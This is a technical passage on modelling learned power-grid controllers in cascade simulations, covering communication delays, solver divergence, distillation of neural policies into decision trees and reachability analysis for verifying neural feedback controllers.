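Delay matters because protection acts on a fixed schedule. Grid2Op, for example, trips an overloaded line after three five-minute steps. If the measurement takes one step to arrive and the command takes another, the load is shed five minutes before the line would trip. With one more step of delay, the command may come too late. Delay can also make the policy act twice on the same overload. If the clipped policy sheds 0.4 of the load and then receives the old value of 1.6 again, it sheds 0.4 of the remaining load, and the total shed rises from 40% to 64%.

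A coordinator such as HELICS can delay or drop messages itself, or route them through a network simulator. *Simulation-Integrated Distributed Optimal Power Flow for Unbalanced Power Distribution Systems* (2022) used HELICS to route the messages of each area's controller this way. If the system model delivers every value instantly, a helpful controller has more time to act than it would in practice, and the cascade estimate is again too low.

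### Time steps that differ from training

PyCIGAR simulates the grid in one-second steps, but its policy acts every 35 seconds. Roberts and colleagues chose the inverter settings so the inverters would respond faster than the policy acts. The policy's inputs include the average strength of the oscillation since its last action and the highest value over several previous actions. If a modeler called this policy every second, the average would cover one second instead of 35, and the inverters might still be responding to the previous command. The inputs could then differ from those in training even if the grid was in a familiar state.

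The simplest remedy is to keep the training schedule and hold each action until the next one is due. This is possible in mosaik because each simulator can have its own time interval, as *ANALYSE* (2023) explains. The opposite problem occurs when the system model's steps are longer than the policy's interval. In an hourly model of a water network, a controller trained to act every five minutes can act only once per hour instead of 12 times. If the missed actions would have helped, the model overestimates the cascade.

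### When the power-flow solver fails

A power-flow solver starts from a guess and improves it until supply, demand and line flows balance at every bus. Sometimes it diverges, meaning it never reaches a balance. Either the grid has collapsed and has no workable state, or such a state exists and the solver failed to find it. According to *Evaluating Feasibility within Power Flow* (2018), engineers generally can't tell which has happened. *Robust Sequential Steady-State Analysis of Cascading Outages* (Pandey, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) reports the same problem in existing tools for simulating cascades.

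Solvers fail often enough to matter. *Robust Power Flow and Three-Phase Power Flow Analyses* (2018) tested two models of the eastern US grid, each with more than 76,000 nodes. On both models, a standard commercial tool diverged after the loss of two generators, and again after the loss of two generators and two lines or other branches. A more robust solver called SUGAR found a solution in all four cases. A simulation that used the standard tool and treated divergence as collapse would have recorded four blackouts, even though the power flow equations had a solution each time.

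Researchers handle divergence in several ways. *HUGO* (2024) describes Grid2Op's rule, which ends the run as a failure. *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems* (2014) treats an isolated part of the grid with no solution as blacked out and continues simulating the rest. *Exploiting sparse structures and synergy designs to advance situational awareness* (2024) adds an artificial supply at each bus and finds the smallest additions, measured by their squares, that make the equations balance. These additions show where power is short and by how much. *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* found no consensus on such modeling assumptions.

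Suppose a modeler runs 1,000 cascades on a grid with 10,000 MW of demand. In 950 runs, the solver works throughout and the average loss is 100 MW. In the other 50, the solver fails after an average loss of 400 MW, in a part of the grid that still supplies 1,500 MW. The table shows how the scoring rule alone changes the expected loss, assuming that the artificial additions average 700 MW.

| Treatment of the 50 failed runs | Loss assigned to each | Expected loss over all runs |
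| --- | --- | --- |
| Discard them | none | 100 MW |
| Stop at the last solved state | 400 MW | 115 MW |
| Add the shortage at each bus | 1,100 MW | 150 MW |
| Black out the unsolved part | 1,900 MW | 190 MW |
| Black out the whole grid | 10,000 MW | 595 MW |

Discarding runs in which the solver fails probably gives too low an estimate of the loss, because solvers tend to fail in severely stressed states. Stopping at the last solved state leaves out any later losses. Calculating the smallest possible load cut can also give too low an estimate, since real load-shedding equipment doesn't find that minimum. Blacking out the unsolved part overstates the loss if the failure came from the solver rather than the grid, but understates it if the collapse would have spread. Counting each failed run as a total blackout gives the highest possible estimate.

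*Robust Probabilistic Analysis of Transmission Power Systems based on Equivalent Circuit Formulation* (2018) gives direct evidence about this last rule. On a 13,659-bus grid with uncertain demand, the SUGAR solver gave a lower probability of collapse than a standard tool in every scenario. SUGAR's estimates may still be too high, because its failure to find a solution does not prove that none exists.

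The scoring rule can also distort comparisons between controllers. *HUGO* reports that the solver sometimes fails when the grid is far from its original layout. A learned controller that frequently rearranges substations will reach such states more often than a passive one, so it may accumulate more failures caused by the solver. The rule can affect training too. *Deriving AC OPF Solutions via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) ends the episode with a reward of −5,000 when the solver diverges, so the policy learns to avoid states that are hard to compute as well as dangerous ones.

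Repairing each failed case takes time. *RestoreBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can restore convergence, allows up to 10 attempts and 2,400 seconds per case. At that limit, repairing the 50 failed runs would take 33 hours. A faster check is to report the estimate under two extreme rules, which here gives 115 and 595 MW.

### Computing time

*PowerNet* (2020) reports 35.8 milliseconds per action for a learned controller on a microgrid with 40 generating units. At that speed, if each of the 60,000 runs mentioned earlier for one size distribution needs 100 decisions, the network's calculations alone take about 60 hours on one machine. The runs are independent, so a modeler can divide them among many machines.

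The grid calculation can be just as slow. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewrote five power-system tasks to run entirely on a graphics processor. In a task with 12 devices on a 141-bus grid, the new version ran 414,506 steps per second, while two conventional versions ran 203 and 233. At those speeds, six million steps would take about 15 seconds instead of seven or eight hours. The gain was only 22-fold in a task that needed no external solver, which suggests that solver calls were the main bottleneck. The speed may not carry over to cascades, because the program prepares its main matrices once for a fixed network, and a cascade changes the network each time a line fails.

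Some simulators can't run in parallel. In *ReLIC*, Levin, Melander and colleagues trained controllers on a simplified transmission model with up to 4,000 buses, but they struggled to go beyond 25 with the commercial simulator PowerWorld, which could not run several copies at once. Coordinating simulators also takes time. Aziz and colleagues made their voltage-control simulation more than four times faster by running each simulator only when it had something to compute, instead of stepping all of them together.

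A real-time test bed is useful for checking a few selected cases, but it takes ten minutes to simulate ten minutes of operation. At that rate, 60,000 ten-minute runs would take 10,000 hours, or more than a year.

### Access to the weights

Embedding a controller requires its trained network, which the owner may not want to share. Mukherjee and colleagues designed their training method for microgrids with different owners. Each owner keeps its policy and measurements private, and a central coordinator receives only the weights of the critics, separate networks that estimate how good an action is. This protects the owners' data, but it leaves anyone simulating the whole region without the policies. The method also still needs a shared model of the grid, because the simulator used for training contained all three microgrids.

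An owner can let others query a policy without revealing its weights by supplying a compiled program, for example in FMI format, or by running the network on its own computer and exchanging messages with the simulation. Aziz and colleagues describe a mosaik interface that works with programs running as separate processes. Either arrangement gives the modeler the network's actions but rules out any analysis that needs the weights. A remote link also adds a delay to every one of millions of decisions. The modeler must know which version of the network the owner supplied, and if the controller updates its weights in service, the simulation must include those updates too.

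### What embedding guarantees

For a given input, an embedded policy acts as the actual network would, even in unfamiliar states, where a fitted imitation might act differently. This is true only if the modeler copies the network's settings as well as its weights. For example, some policies assign a probability to each action and pick one at random according to those probabilities, so a simulation that always took the most probable action would be running a different controller.

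This guarantee matters most when the grid is under stress. Pan and colleagues ran a policy for scheduling generators on a 118-bus grid in PowerZooJax. It overloaded lines in 36% of their evaluations under familiar conditions, 49% when they cut line ratings to 85%, and 41% when they raised demand by 15%. For a second version, trained with penalties for violations, the rate rose from 6% under familiar conditions to 16% with the lower ratings and 9% with the higher demand. A modeler who applied the familiar rates to the stressed grid would have underestimated how often lines overloaded, by more than half for the second version with the lower ratings.

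The trained network may receive a different input in the simulation than the real device would. The input depends on the adapter, sensors, communication network and timing, and on the accuracy of the physical model. Suppose the simulation puts the example line at ρ = 1.0 when the real loading would be 1.6. The trained network correctly sheds 0.2 of the load in the simulation, while the real device sheds 0.4 or all of it, depending on its software. Assuming perfect sensors and instant communication tends to make the cascade estimate too low for a controller that helps. Counting every solver failure as a blackout makes the estimate too high, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

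## Replacing the network with rules or a decision tree

An embedded policy needs the trained network, or a connection to it, and a detailed observation at every step. Many agent-based models don't compute such observations, and the network's owner may allow a limited number of queries but no permanent connection. In either case, the modeler can fit a surrogate, usually a decision tree, and put it into the system model instead.

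A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares an input with a threshold, such as "is line 12 above 110% of its rating?", and leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds an action. A tree with 100 leaves is equivalent to 100 if-then rules, which a modeler can read and copy into almost any program. Rules can also be added to models that consist entirely of equations. *Sparse Oblique Decision Tree for Power System Security Rules Extraction and Embedding* (2020) describes a method that learns rules for keeping a grid secure and writes them as linear constraints in economic dispatch, the calculation that sets each generator's output. Those rules don't imitate a controller, but a surrogate for one could be added to a model in the same form.

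### Fitting a tree to the network

Researchers call the process distillation, and the trained network is the teacher. A thorough version has six steps:

1. Run the network in a simulator, and record each observation together with the action the network chose.
2. Fit a tree that predicts the action from the observation.
3. Put the tree in control of the simulated grid, and record the states it reaches.
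4. Query the network in each of those states for the action it would have taken, without carrying that action out.
5. Add the new pairs to the old ones, and fit a new tree to all of them.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times, then keep the tree that does best on separate test runs.

Plain imitation, or behavior cloning, stops after step 2. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the full loop as DAgger, short for dataset aggregation.

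One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game with a track that the kart could fall off. A program that only imitated a human driver kept falling off, no matter how many laps it learned from. The laps were nearly all alike, and few showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a second game, the teacher always jumped well before an obstacle, so a program that only imitated it never learned what to do when standing against one. Recordings of a good grid controller have a similar gap, because they contain few severe overloads.

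Step 4 requires the network's actions but not its weights. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, fitted trees with DAgger without access to the original controller's internals. A modeler could do the same with a vendor's compiled controller. A log of past operation is not enough, because the tree will reach states that the log doesn't contain.

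### Why small errors grow

Suppose a tree fitted by plain imitation picks the wrong action with probability ε per step in states the network visits, and a run lasts T steps. After its first mistake, the tree may be in states it never learned about, and in the worst case it is wrong at every remaining step. A first mistake at step 1 then leads to T wrong actions, a first mistake at step 2 leads to T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong actions is at most

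ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is about 5, whereas errors that didn't compound would add up to only 0.1. Doubling the run length roughly quadruples the bound. Ross and colleagues give it in the simpler form T²ε.

DAgger measures the error rate on states the tree itself reaches, which removes the mismatch between the states used to judge the tree and those it meets in use. If a single mistake adds at most u to the cost of the rest of the run, the total extra cost is at most about uTε, which grows in proportion to T. In the example, with u = 2, this bound is 0.2.

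This improvement depends on u being small, which Ross and colleagues expect when the teacher could recover from a mistake within a few steps. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u is as large as T and the bound is again quadratic in T. On a grid, a controller can often reverse a poor switching action, but it can't quickly restore power to a district or return a damaged line to service. DAgger's advantage is therefore probably smallest during a cascade.

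*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that plain imitation can also achieve linear rather than quadratic growth if the fitting procedure uses logarithmic loss, which penalizes a model for giving the teacher's action a low probability. The proof covers a teacher that always takes the same action in the same state, and it assumes that the candidate models include the teacher. A tree with 100 leaves generally can't reproduce a neural network exactly, so a modeler can't rely on this result for a small surrogate.

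### Giving more weight to costly mistakes

Some disagreements with the network also matter more than others. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives the example of a corridor in which the teacher walks left and turns off just before the end to collect the full reward. A student that always walks left disagrees with the teacher only at the turn, but earns nothing. One that always walks right earns nearly the full reward because it reaches another exit, even though it disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere.

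Their algorithm, VIPER, adds a weight to each state in the DAgger loop:

weight = value if the network continues − value after the worst available action.

VIPER weights each state by how much the worst action would reduce the total future reward that the network's value function predicts, and it samples states for fitting each tree in proportion to these weights. If the worst action would black out 500 MW in one state and 5 MW in another, and reward is proportional to the power supplied, the first state is 100 times as likely to be sampled. The tree then uses more of its leaves on decisions where a mistake loses more reward. In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAgger without weights needed 7,967. For a region with several learned controllers, *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to agents that act together.

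A drawback of the weights for cascade studies is that they come from the network's own reward predictions, which in off-distribution states are as untested as its actions. VIPER also lacks DAgger's formal guarantee when the student is a tree, because the proof needs a kind of loss function that trees don't have.

Some methods optimize a tree directly for performance instead of training it to imitate a network. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) contrasts the two approaches and finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. A directly optimized tree may well be the better controller, but it isn't trained to reproduce the network's mistakes, and a modeler needs those mistakes in the model to estimate cascades. For the same reason, the modeler should finish step 6 by keeping the tree that behaves most like the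 network, even if another tree keeps the grid running longer.

### A tree that outlasted its network

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a grid controller. They first trained a neural network to choose among 219 changes to the layout of a 14-bus grid in Grid2Op. They then ran the network and recorded states in which at least one line exceeded 85% of its limit. For each state, they sampled three actions from the network's probabilities, so the same state could appear with different actions.

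They fitted two surrogates to these records: a tree with 100 leaves and at most 18 tests in a row, and a random forest, which combines the outputs of 100 much larger trees. They do not describe any round in which a surrogate took control and the network supplied corrections, so the procedure corresponds to plain imitation.

In test states, the tree chose the network's most probable action 78.3% of the time and one of its three most probable 99.9% of the time. Dmitruka and Freivalds then ran every controller on 100 scenarios kept out of training, each up to three weeks long.

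| Controller | Agreement with network's top choice | Survived one week | Survived two weeks | Completed three weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No action | – | 26 | 8 | 3 |
| Network | – | 72 | 53 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 85 | 72 | 59 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 85 | 72 | 59 |

The network failed in 63 runs and the tree in 41. Averaged over the total simulated time, the network failed once every 21 days and the tree once every 40 days.

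Dmitruka and Freivalds wanted a controller that operators could inspect and eventually deploy, so the tree's lower failure rate is a good result for them. A cascade model that used the tree to represent the network would understate failures, because the simulated controller would lose the grid about half as often as the original. This is an inference from their results, since they didn't propose the tree as a stand-in. The inference covers only how often failures begin, because a Grid2Op run ends before a large outage can develop.

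Part of the gap may come from how each controller chose its actions. The network sampled its actions from its probabilities, so it sometimes took a poor action where several were about equally likely, while the tree always takes the same action for the same input. Dmitruka and Freivalds name this as one likely reason for the tree's better performance, but they report no run in which the network always took its top choice. A real device might be set up to do that, and it might then survive about as long as the tree.

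The tree also relies on different information from the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds measured how much each controller depended on each input. The network's most important input was the loading of one line, while the tree's was the busbar to which one piece of equipment was connected. As a group, line loadings mattered most to the network, and busbar positions mattered most to the tree. They warn that the tree's rules may generalize poorly if the same layout occurs under different electrical conditions. A cascade can create such conditions within minutes, as loadings jump while most equipment stays on the same busbars. The network would probably react to the new loadings, but the tree might repeat its earlier action.

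In one scenario that hints at this weakness, the tree completed all three weeks but briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. Grid2Op allows short overloads, but a system model with more detailed protection might trip the line. The same tree could therefore make failures look too rare in one simulator and too common in another.

Speed is a weak reason to prefer the tree in this kind of simulation. A tree is faster to evaluate than a network, but the reported totals come to 3.0 milliseconds per step with the tree and 3.1 with the network. The power-flow calculation presumably takes most of that time.

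### What average agreement hides

The random forest matched the network's top choice much less often than the tree did, but the forest and the tree performed almost identically in closed loop, and both survived longer than the network. Agreement with the network therefore did not predict how long a surrogate would survive.

Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared several measures of fidelity, meaning how closely a surrogate matches the original. They looked at how often the two chose the same action, the future reward each would collect from many starting states, and their average scores. Agreement on actions predicted performance fairly well in a game where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. In a car-racing game, however, surrogates that agreed with the original up to about 60% of the time were unusable.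 The random forest for the grid had similar agreement but outlasted the controller it was trained to imitate, so an agreement percentage means little without knowing how many actions would have been good enough.

The choice of test states also matters. The hill-climbing game has only two inputs, so Dahlin and colleagues could check 100 values of each, or 10,000 states in all. Checking 100 values for the loading of each of the 20 lines on the 14-bus grid would take 10⁴⁰ states. The modeler therefore has to test a sample of grid states, and a sample from ordinary operation contains very few cascades.

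Let A be the overall agreement and q the share of tested states that belong to cascades. If all the disagreements fall in cascades, the agreement there is

1 − (1 − A)/q,

or zero if this is negative. Suppose that q is 0.1% and A is 99.9%. Among a million tested states, 1,000 belong to cascades and 1,000 are disagreements, so the surrogate could be wrong in every cascade state. To guarantee 90% agreement in cascades, the overall figure would have to reach 99.99%. The tree's 78.3% would guarantee nothing unless cascades made up more than 21.7% of the sample.

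A decision tree is likely to disagree with the network mostly in rare states. A standard fitting procedure reduces the total number of errors, so it assigns most of a tree's limited leaves to common states. On the 14-bus grid, two of the 219 actions dominated the network's choices under stress. A surrogate that usually predicts those two correctly can score well even if it never reproduces the network's unusual responses.

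The percentage for the top three actions is even weaker evidence, because the network's second-ranked action may change a different substation and have very different effects on the flow of power.

A tree can earn a perfect score in closed-loop testing and still have a fault. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree of 31 nodes for a simplified version of Pong, and it got the maximum score in testing. They then used a program to search all possible starting positions and found a failure near the edge of the screen, where the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, although they could not rule out that it failed from others. They added one test at the top of the tree and could then prove that the corrected tree never loses. The proof applies only to the tree, so in a cascade model, a surrogate with such a proof could still represent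 a network that fails.

### What a tree does beyond its data

A decision tree returns an action for every possible input. Its thresholds divide the range of each input into intervals, and the outermost intervals have no end, so the actions assigned there extend indefinitely beyond the data. If the highest threshold for a line's loading is 105%, the tree may return the same action at 106% and at 300%.

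The policy from the previous section sheds a fraction 2·max(0, ρ − 0.9) of the load and was trained on loadings ρ up to 1.1. Suppose a modeler fits a tree to it with thresholds at 1.00 and 1.05, where each leaf holds the average action in its interval. The leaf for the highest loadings holds 0.35, the average action between 1.05 and 1.10. When a cascade raises the loading to 1.6, the tree sheds 35% of the load. The network would shed 40% with clipped inputs and all of it without clipping.

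If the current falls in proportion to load, the tree leaves the line overloaded at 1.04, while the clipped network brings it down to 0.96. The difference of five percentage points in load shed determines whether the line may trip. If each controller acts again before a trip, the loading of 1.04 leads to the tree's next leaf, which sheds a quarter of the remaining load, while the clipped network, at 0.96, sheds 12% of its remaining load. The line is then safe in both cases, but the district has lost 51% of its load with the tree and 47% with the network. The tree therefore overstates the damage compared with the clipped network, whether the line trips or the controllers act again first. Compared with the unclipped network, the tree understates the loss in the district, although a trip could cause more damage elsewhere.

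Leaves can also hold linear formulas instead of fixed actions, as in some of Bastani and colleagues' trees. Beyond the data, the action then changes linearly, with the slope of the outermost leaf's formula. This may imitate an unclipped ReLU network better, but the two slopes may differ.

Unfamiliar combinations of inputs are harder to notice. Two lines may each carry a common loading, even if the two loadings never occurred together in training. The tree sends this state to a leaf whose data came from other combinations, and it doesn't use any input that it doesn't test on the way. The tree for the 14-bus grid makes at most 18 tests in a row, so it can leave out most of a cascade's effects, whereas a neural network usually combines all its inputs.

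A tree also changes its action in jumps, which can cause problems even in familiar states. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) distilled a network that balances a pole on a moving cart into a tree. The network varied its force smoothly, but the tree switched rapidly between pushing one way and the other. A load-shedding surrogate could likewise cut and restore the same block repeatedly, and the simulation might show disturbances that the real controller would never cause.

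### Fitting and testing on cascades

The simplest remedy is to record more stressed states, as Dmitruka and Freivalds did with their 85% threshold, so that quiet periods don't dominate the data. However, the states still come from runs the network controlled, and a state with one line at 90% of its limit and every other line in service is very different from the late stage of a cascade.

Adding noise to the network's actions can extend the recordings to less familiar states. Al-Tamari and Kadour added random disturbances that drove the pole close to falling, and recorded how the network recovered. The resulting tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs. This is weak evidence for infrastructure because the work was a student project on a standard exercise, and they report no comparison with a tree fitted without noise. Small disturbances lead mainly to states near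 familiar ones. A modeler who wants cascade states can reach them more directly by disconnecting several lines at the start of each recording.

The recordings should include the network's poor actions as well as its recoveries, because a stand-in has to fail where the network fails. Removing the poor actions would make sense if the goal were a good controller.

DAgger can do this inside the system model, or in a detailed grid simulator if the system model can't supply the network's inputs. The modeler starts cascades with the tree in control, queries the network at each step, and refits the tree to its outputs. The drawback is that a small tree then has to cover more kinds of state with the same number of leaves. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, point out that DAgger can add states the teacher (here, the network) would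 never encounter, and that these alter the tree's structure and can make it less consistent with the teacher. The modeler can respond by allowing a larger tree. Operators need a tree they can read, but a simulation can use one with thousands of leaves if there is enough data to fit them.

The modeler should then measure how often the tree and the network agree in new cascades, with separate figures for different numbers of lost lines and for early and late stages. Steps within a cascade resemble each other, so the number of independent cascades matters more than the number of steps. If the tree and the network agree at every step of 300 independent cascades, the modeler can be 95% confident that they disagree in no more than about 1% of cascades of that kind.

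A more direct test is to run the same initial outages twice, once with the tree in control and once with the network, and compare the sizes of the cascades. Suppose the network's cascades are 30 MW larger on average in 500 pairs of runs. The modeler can then add 30 MW to the average from a much larger set of runs that used only the tree, as long as both sets draw their initial outages in the same way. This corrects the average but not the frequency of the largest cascades. If one cascade in 10,000 becomes very large, 500 pairs will probably include none, so they can't be used to check whether the tree and the network differ in those cascades.

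## Bounding what the network can do with reachable sets

Simulating more cascades can't rule out an action that a controller takes only in very rare conditions. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) show this in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* with a simulated rover that steers around obstacles while its position estimates drift. They ran 10,000 trajectories from each of many starting states, with random estimation errors. The results barely changed after the first tenth of the runs, but they still missed many states from which the rover could crash. An analysis that covered all the permitted errors at once found those states.

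Reachability analysis works with sets of values instead of single values. Passing a set of inputs through the network bounds the actions the controller can take on those inputs. Passing a set of starting states through the network and the physical equations, step by step, gives a reachable set, which contains every state the system can get to from those starting states. Exact sets are usually too hard to compute, so tools compute larger sets that are guaranteed to contain them.

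### Pushing a range of inputs through the network

Let x be a line's overload as a fraction of its limit, so x = 0 at the limit and x = 1 at twice the limit. A controller relieves the line by shedding load, and u is the flow it removes in one step, in the same units. Suppose a very small network computes

u = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5).

The controller removes the whole overload if the overload is at most half the line's limit, and otherwise removes half the limit. For x between 0 and 1, the true range of u is therefore [0, 0.5].

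Interval arithmetic stores only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity, and computes new ones layer by layer:

1. The first layer forms x and x − 0.5, with ranges [0, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5].
2. The ReLU units replace negative values with zero, which leaves [0, 1] and [0, 0.5].
3. The output layer subtracts the second value from the first. The lowest possible result is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the highest is 1 − 0 = 1.

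The result, [−0.5, 1], is three times as wide as the true range, and its lower end would mean adding load to an overloaded line. The first unit is 0 only when x = 0, and the second is 0.5 only when x = 1, but the intervals don't capture that both units depend on the same x. The calculation is the same for larger networks. The lowest value of each weighted sum uses the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight.

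Splitting the input range tightens the bound. For x in [0, 0.5], the second unit is always 0, and the intervals give the exact answer, [0, 0.5]. For x in [0.5, 1], they give [0, 1], so the combined bound is [0, 1]. With pieces of width 0.25, the bound shrinks to [0, 0.75]. But dividing each of 20 line loadings into ten pieces would produce 10²⁰ boxes to analyze.

The split at 0.5 works well because the second unit switches on there. An exact analysis must consider both cases for every ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative, and k such units can produce up to 2ᵏ combinations. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, let the user limit how many units the method treats exactly. It ranks the units by how much error a simple approximation would add, treats the highest-ranked ones exactly up to that limit, and approximates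 the rest.

### Adding the physical system

A closed-loop analysis alternates between the controller and the physical system, which control engineers call the plant. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, write one step as

next state = x + (F(x) + u(x) + ε)·δ,

where x is now the full state, F describes how the plant changes by itself, u is the network's action, ε is any disturbance from a stated set, and δ is the length of the step. The analysis first computes the range of actions over the current set of states. It then computes every next state those actions and disturbances could produce, encloses the result in a simple shape, and starts again.

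The computed reachable set can be too large even if the range of actions is exact. In the example, the overload after one step is x − u. Its true range falls from [0, 1] to [0, 0.5], and a second step clears the overload. Interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 0.5] from [0, 1] and gets [−0.5, 1]. The upper end is still 1 because the calculation combines an overload of 1 with an action of 0, which the network takes only when there is no overload. The next step gives [−1, 1]. The upper end stays at 1 however many steps the analysis covers, so the analysis can never show that the controller reduces the overload.

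Repeatedly enclosing the reachable set in a simple shape, such as a box, also adds excess, which is called the wrapping effect. After a disturbance, a generator's angle and speed swing around their normal values. With suitable scaling and no damping, the pair moves around a circle. Suppose the uncertainty about the two forms a square, and each step covers an eighth of a swing. The first step turns the square by 45 degrees, and the smallest upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide. Each later step turns the latest box and encloses it in another that is √2 times as wide. After one full swing, the true set is back where it started at its original size, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide.

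Early tools translated the network into a form that existing software for physical systems could analyze, but they often overestimated the reachable set by a wide margin, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026).

### What other set shapes keep

More elaborate shapes keep some of the relationships that intervals lose. A zonotope is the set of points formed by adding multiples of fixed directions to a center, with each multiplier between −1 and 1. Different quantities can share a multiplier, so a zonotope preserves linear relationships between them.

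In the example, x = 0.5 + 0.5α, with α between −1 and 1. The first ReLU unit passes x unchanged. The second has a kink within this range, so the analysis encloses its output in a sloping band, 0.125 + 0.25α ± 0.125. Subtracting this band from x cancels part of the α term and leaves u = 0.375 + 0.25α ± 0.125, or [0, 0.75]. Zonotopes also avoid the growth in the generator example, because a rotated zonotope is still a zonotope and doesn't have to be enclosed in a new box.

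A star set adds linear inequalities that the multipliers must satisfy. It can therefore enclose the second unit's output in a triangle instead of a band, where the output is at least 0, at least x − 0.5, and at most x/2. Then u lies between x/2 and the smaller of x and 0.5, which gives the true range. But finding each bound requires solving a small optimization problem.

| Set shape | Flow removed, u | Overload after one step |
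| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | −0.5 to 1 | −1 to 1.5 |
| Zonotope | 0 to 0.75 | −0.25 to 0.5 |
| Star set | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| True range | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |

With intervals, the analysis can't rule out that the overload grows. With either the zonotope or the star set, it shows that the overload falls by at least half. The star set is exact here because the network has only one kink in the range. In deeper networks, star sets with this approximation also accumulate overestimation error.

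Taylor models keep curved relationships by representing each quantity as a polynomial in the starting values, plus an interval to cover the polynomial's error. This suits physical equations, such as the one for the heating of a line, which rises with the square of its current. The polynomial is most accurate near the center of the set, a serious weakness when the set is wide. Xie and Alanwar (2026) show this in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* with the sigmoid, an S-shaped function between 0 and 1 that many networks contain. For inputs from −4 to 4, a Taylor polynomial of degree 4 is wrong by up to 0.82, and one of degree 32 by up to 700. A Chebyshev polynomial of degree 4, which they fit to the whole range instead of its center, is wrong by at most 0.031.

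They then analyzed a small oscillating system with a sigmoid in its damping, starting both methods from the same set. The Taylor set was 2.7 times the size of the Chebyshev set by step 17, 7.8 times by step 20 and 30 times at step 21, just before the Taylor analysis broke down. The Chebyshev set stayed close to simulated trajectories for all 100 steps. In a separate test of six cases that appeared safe in simulation, the Chebyshev method proved safety in five, the Taylor method in three and interval arithmetic in none. A failed proof is therefore poor evidence that a controller is dangerous. Wide sets are also typical of cascades, where line loadings can vary far more than in normal operation.

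### How loose the sets are in practice

Lin and colleagues compared their own method, RoVer-CoRe, with NNV 2.0, a widely used tool that combines star sets for the network with zonotopes for the plant. They tested both on a simulated rover with three state variables (two for position and one for heading), controlled by a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 128 units, in a setting with a single obstacle. The task was a backward analysis: find all starting states from which the rover might hit the obstacle within a given time. The equivalent for a power grid would be to find the states that could lead to a blackout.

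With a time limit of half a second, NNV's set had 1.9 times the volume of RoVer-CoRe's. At 2.5 seconds it had 3.2 times the volume, which would make it about 1.5 times as wide in each of the three dimensions if the difference were spread evenly. Lin and colleagues attribute the widening gap to the wrapping effect, since NNV enclosed the set in a box at every step. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and RoVer-CoRe took about half a minute on a graphics processor.

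This is one comparison on one system, run by the developers of the better-performing method. RoVer-CoRe starts from approximate bounds on the network's output, so its sets are also larger than the true ones, and NNV's sets exceed the true ones by more than these ratios show. But RoVer-CoRe would not be a practical replacement for NNV on a grid, because it stores a value at every point of a mesh covering the state space. The mesh has 100 points for each state variable, so each added variable multiplies the number of points by 100.

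### How large a system the tools can handle

An annual competition tests such tools on neural networks that control physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results, from four tools and 12 benchmark tasks. The tasks include vehicles, aircraft and pendulums, but no infrastructure. The table shows the longest and largest tasks.

| Task | State variables | Time covered | Controller steps | Result |
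| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart steadied by a rotating weight | 4 | 20 s | 20 | Three tools proved it, in 3 to 66 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 5 s | 50 | Two tools proved it, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | One tool proved it, for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | No tool proved it for the full starting set |

The largest state dimension was 12, in the quadrotor and airplane tasks. Two tools succeeded on the quadrotor task, and the slower one split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. A third tool could prove the result only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide. In the airplane task, three tools found that the controller breaks its requirement. In the docking task, simulations looked stable, but one tool's reachable set grew uncontrollably. The returning tools proved and disproved essentially the same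 cases as in 2025, although one became much faster.

A grid is far larger. The simplest dynamic model of a generator has two state variables, its angle and speed, so 12 variables would cover six generators. The models of the eastern US grid used to test power-flow solvers have more than 76,000 nodes each. The competition's controllers have at most 12 inputs and 1,000 neurons, while the controller described at the start, for a grid with 59 lines and 10 generators, has more than 100 inputs.

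For a grid controller that acts every five minutes, 50 steps cover more than four hours, so the limited number of steps is less of an obstacle than it appears. But line trips cause a difficulty that these tasks mostly lack. If the reachable set includes both states in which a line trips and states in which it stays in service, the analysis has to follow two different grids. With 20 such lines, there can be about a million combinations after one step.

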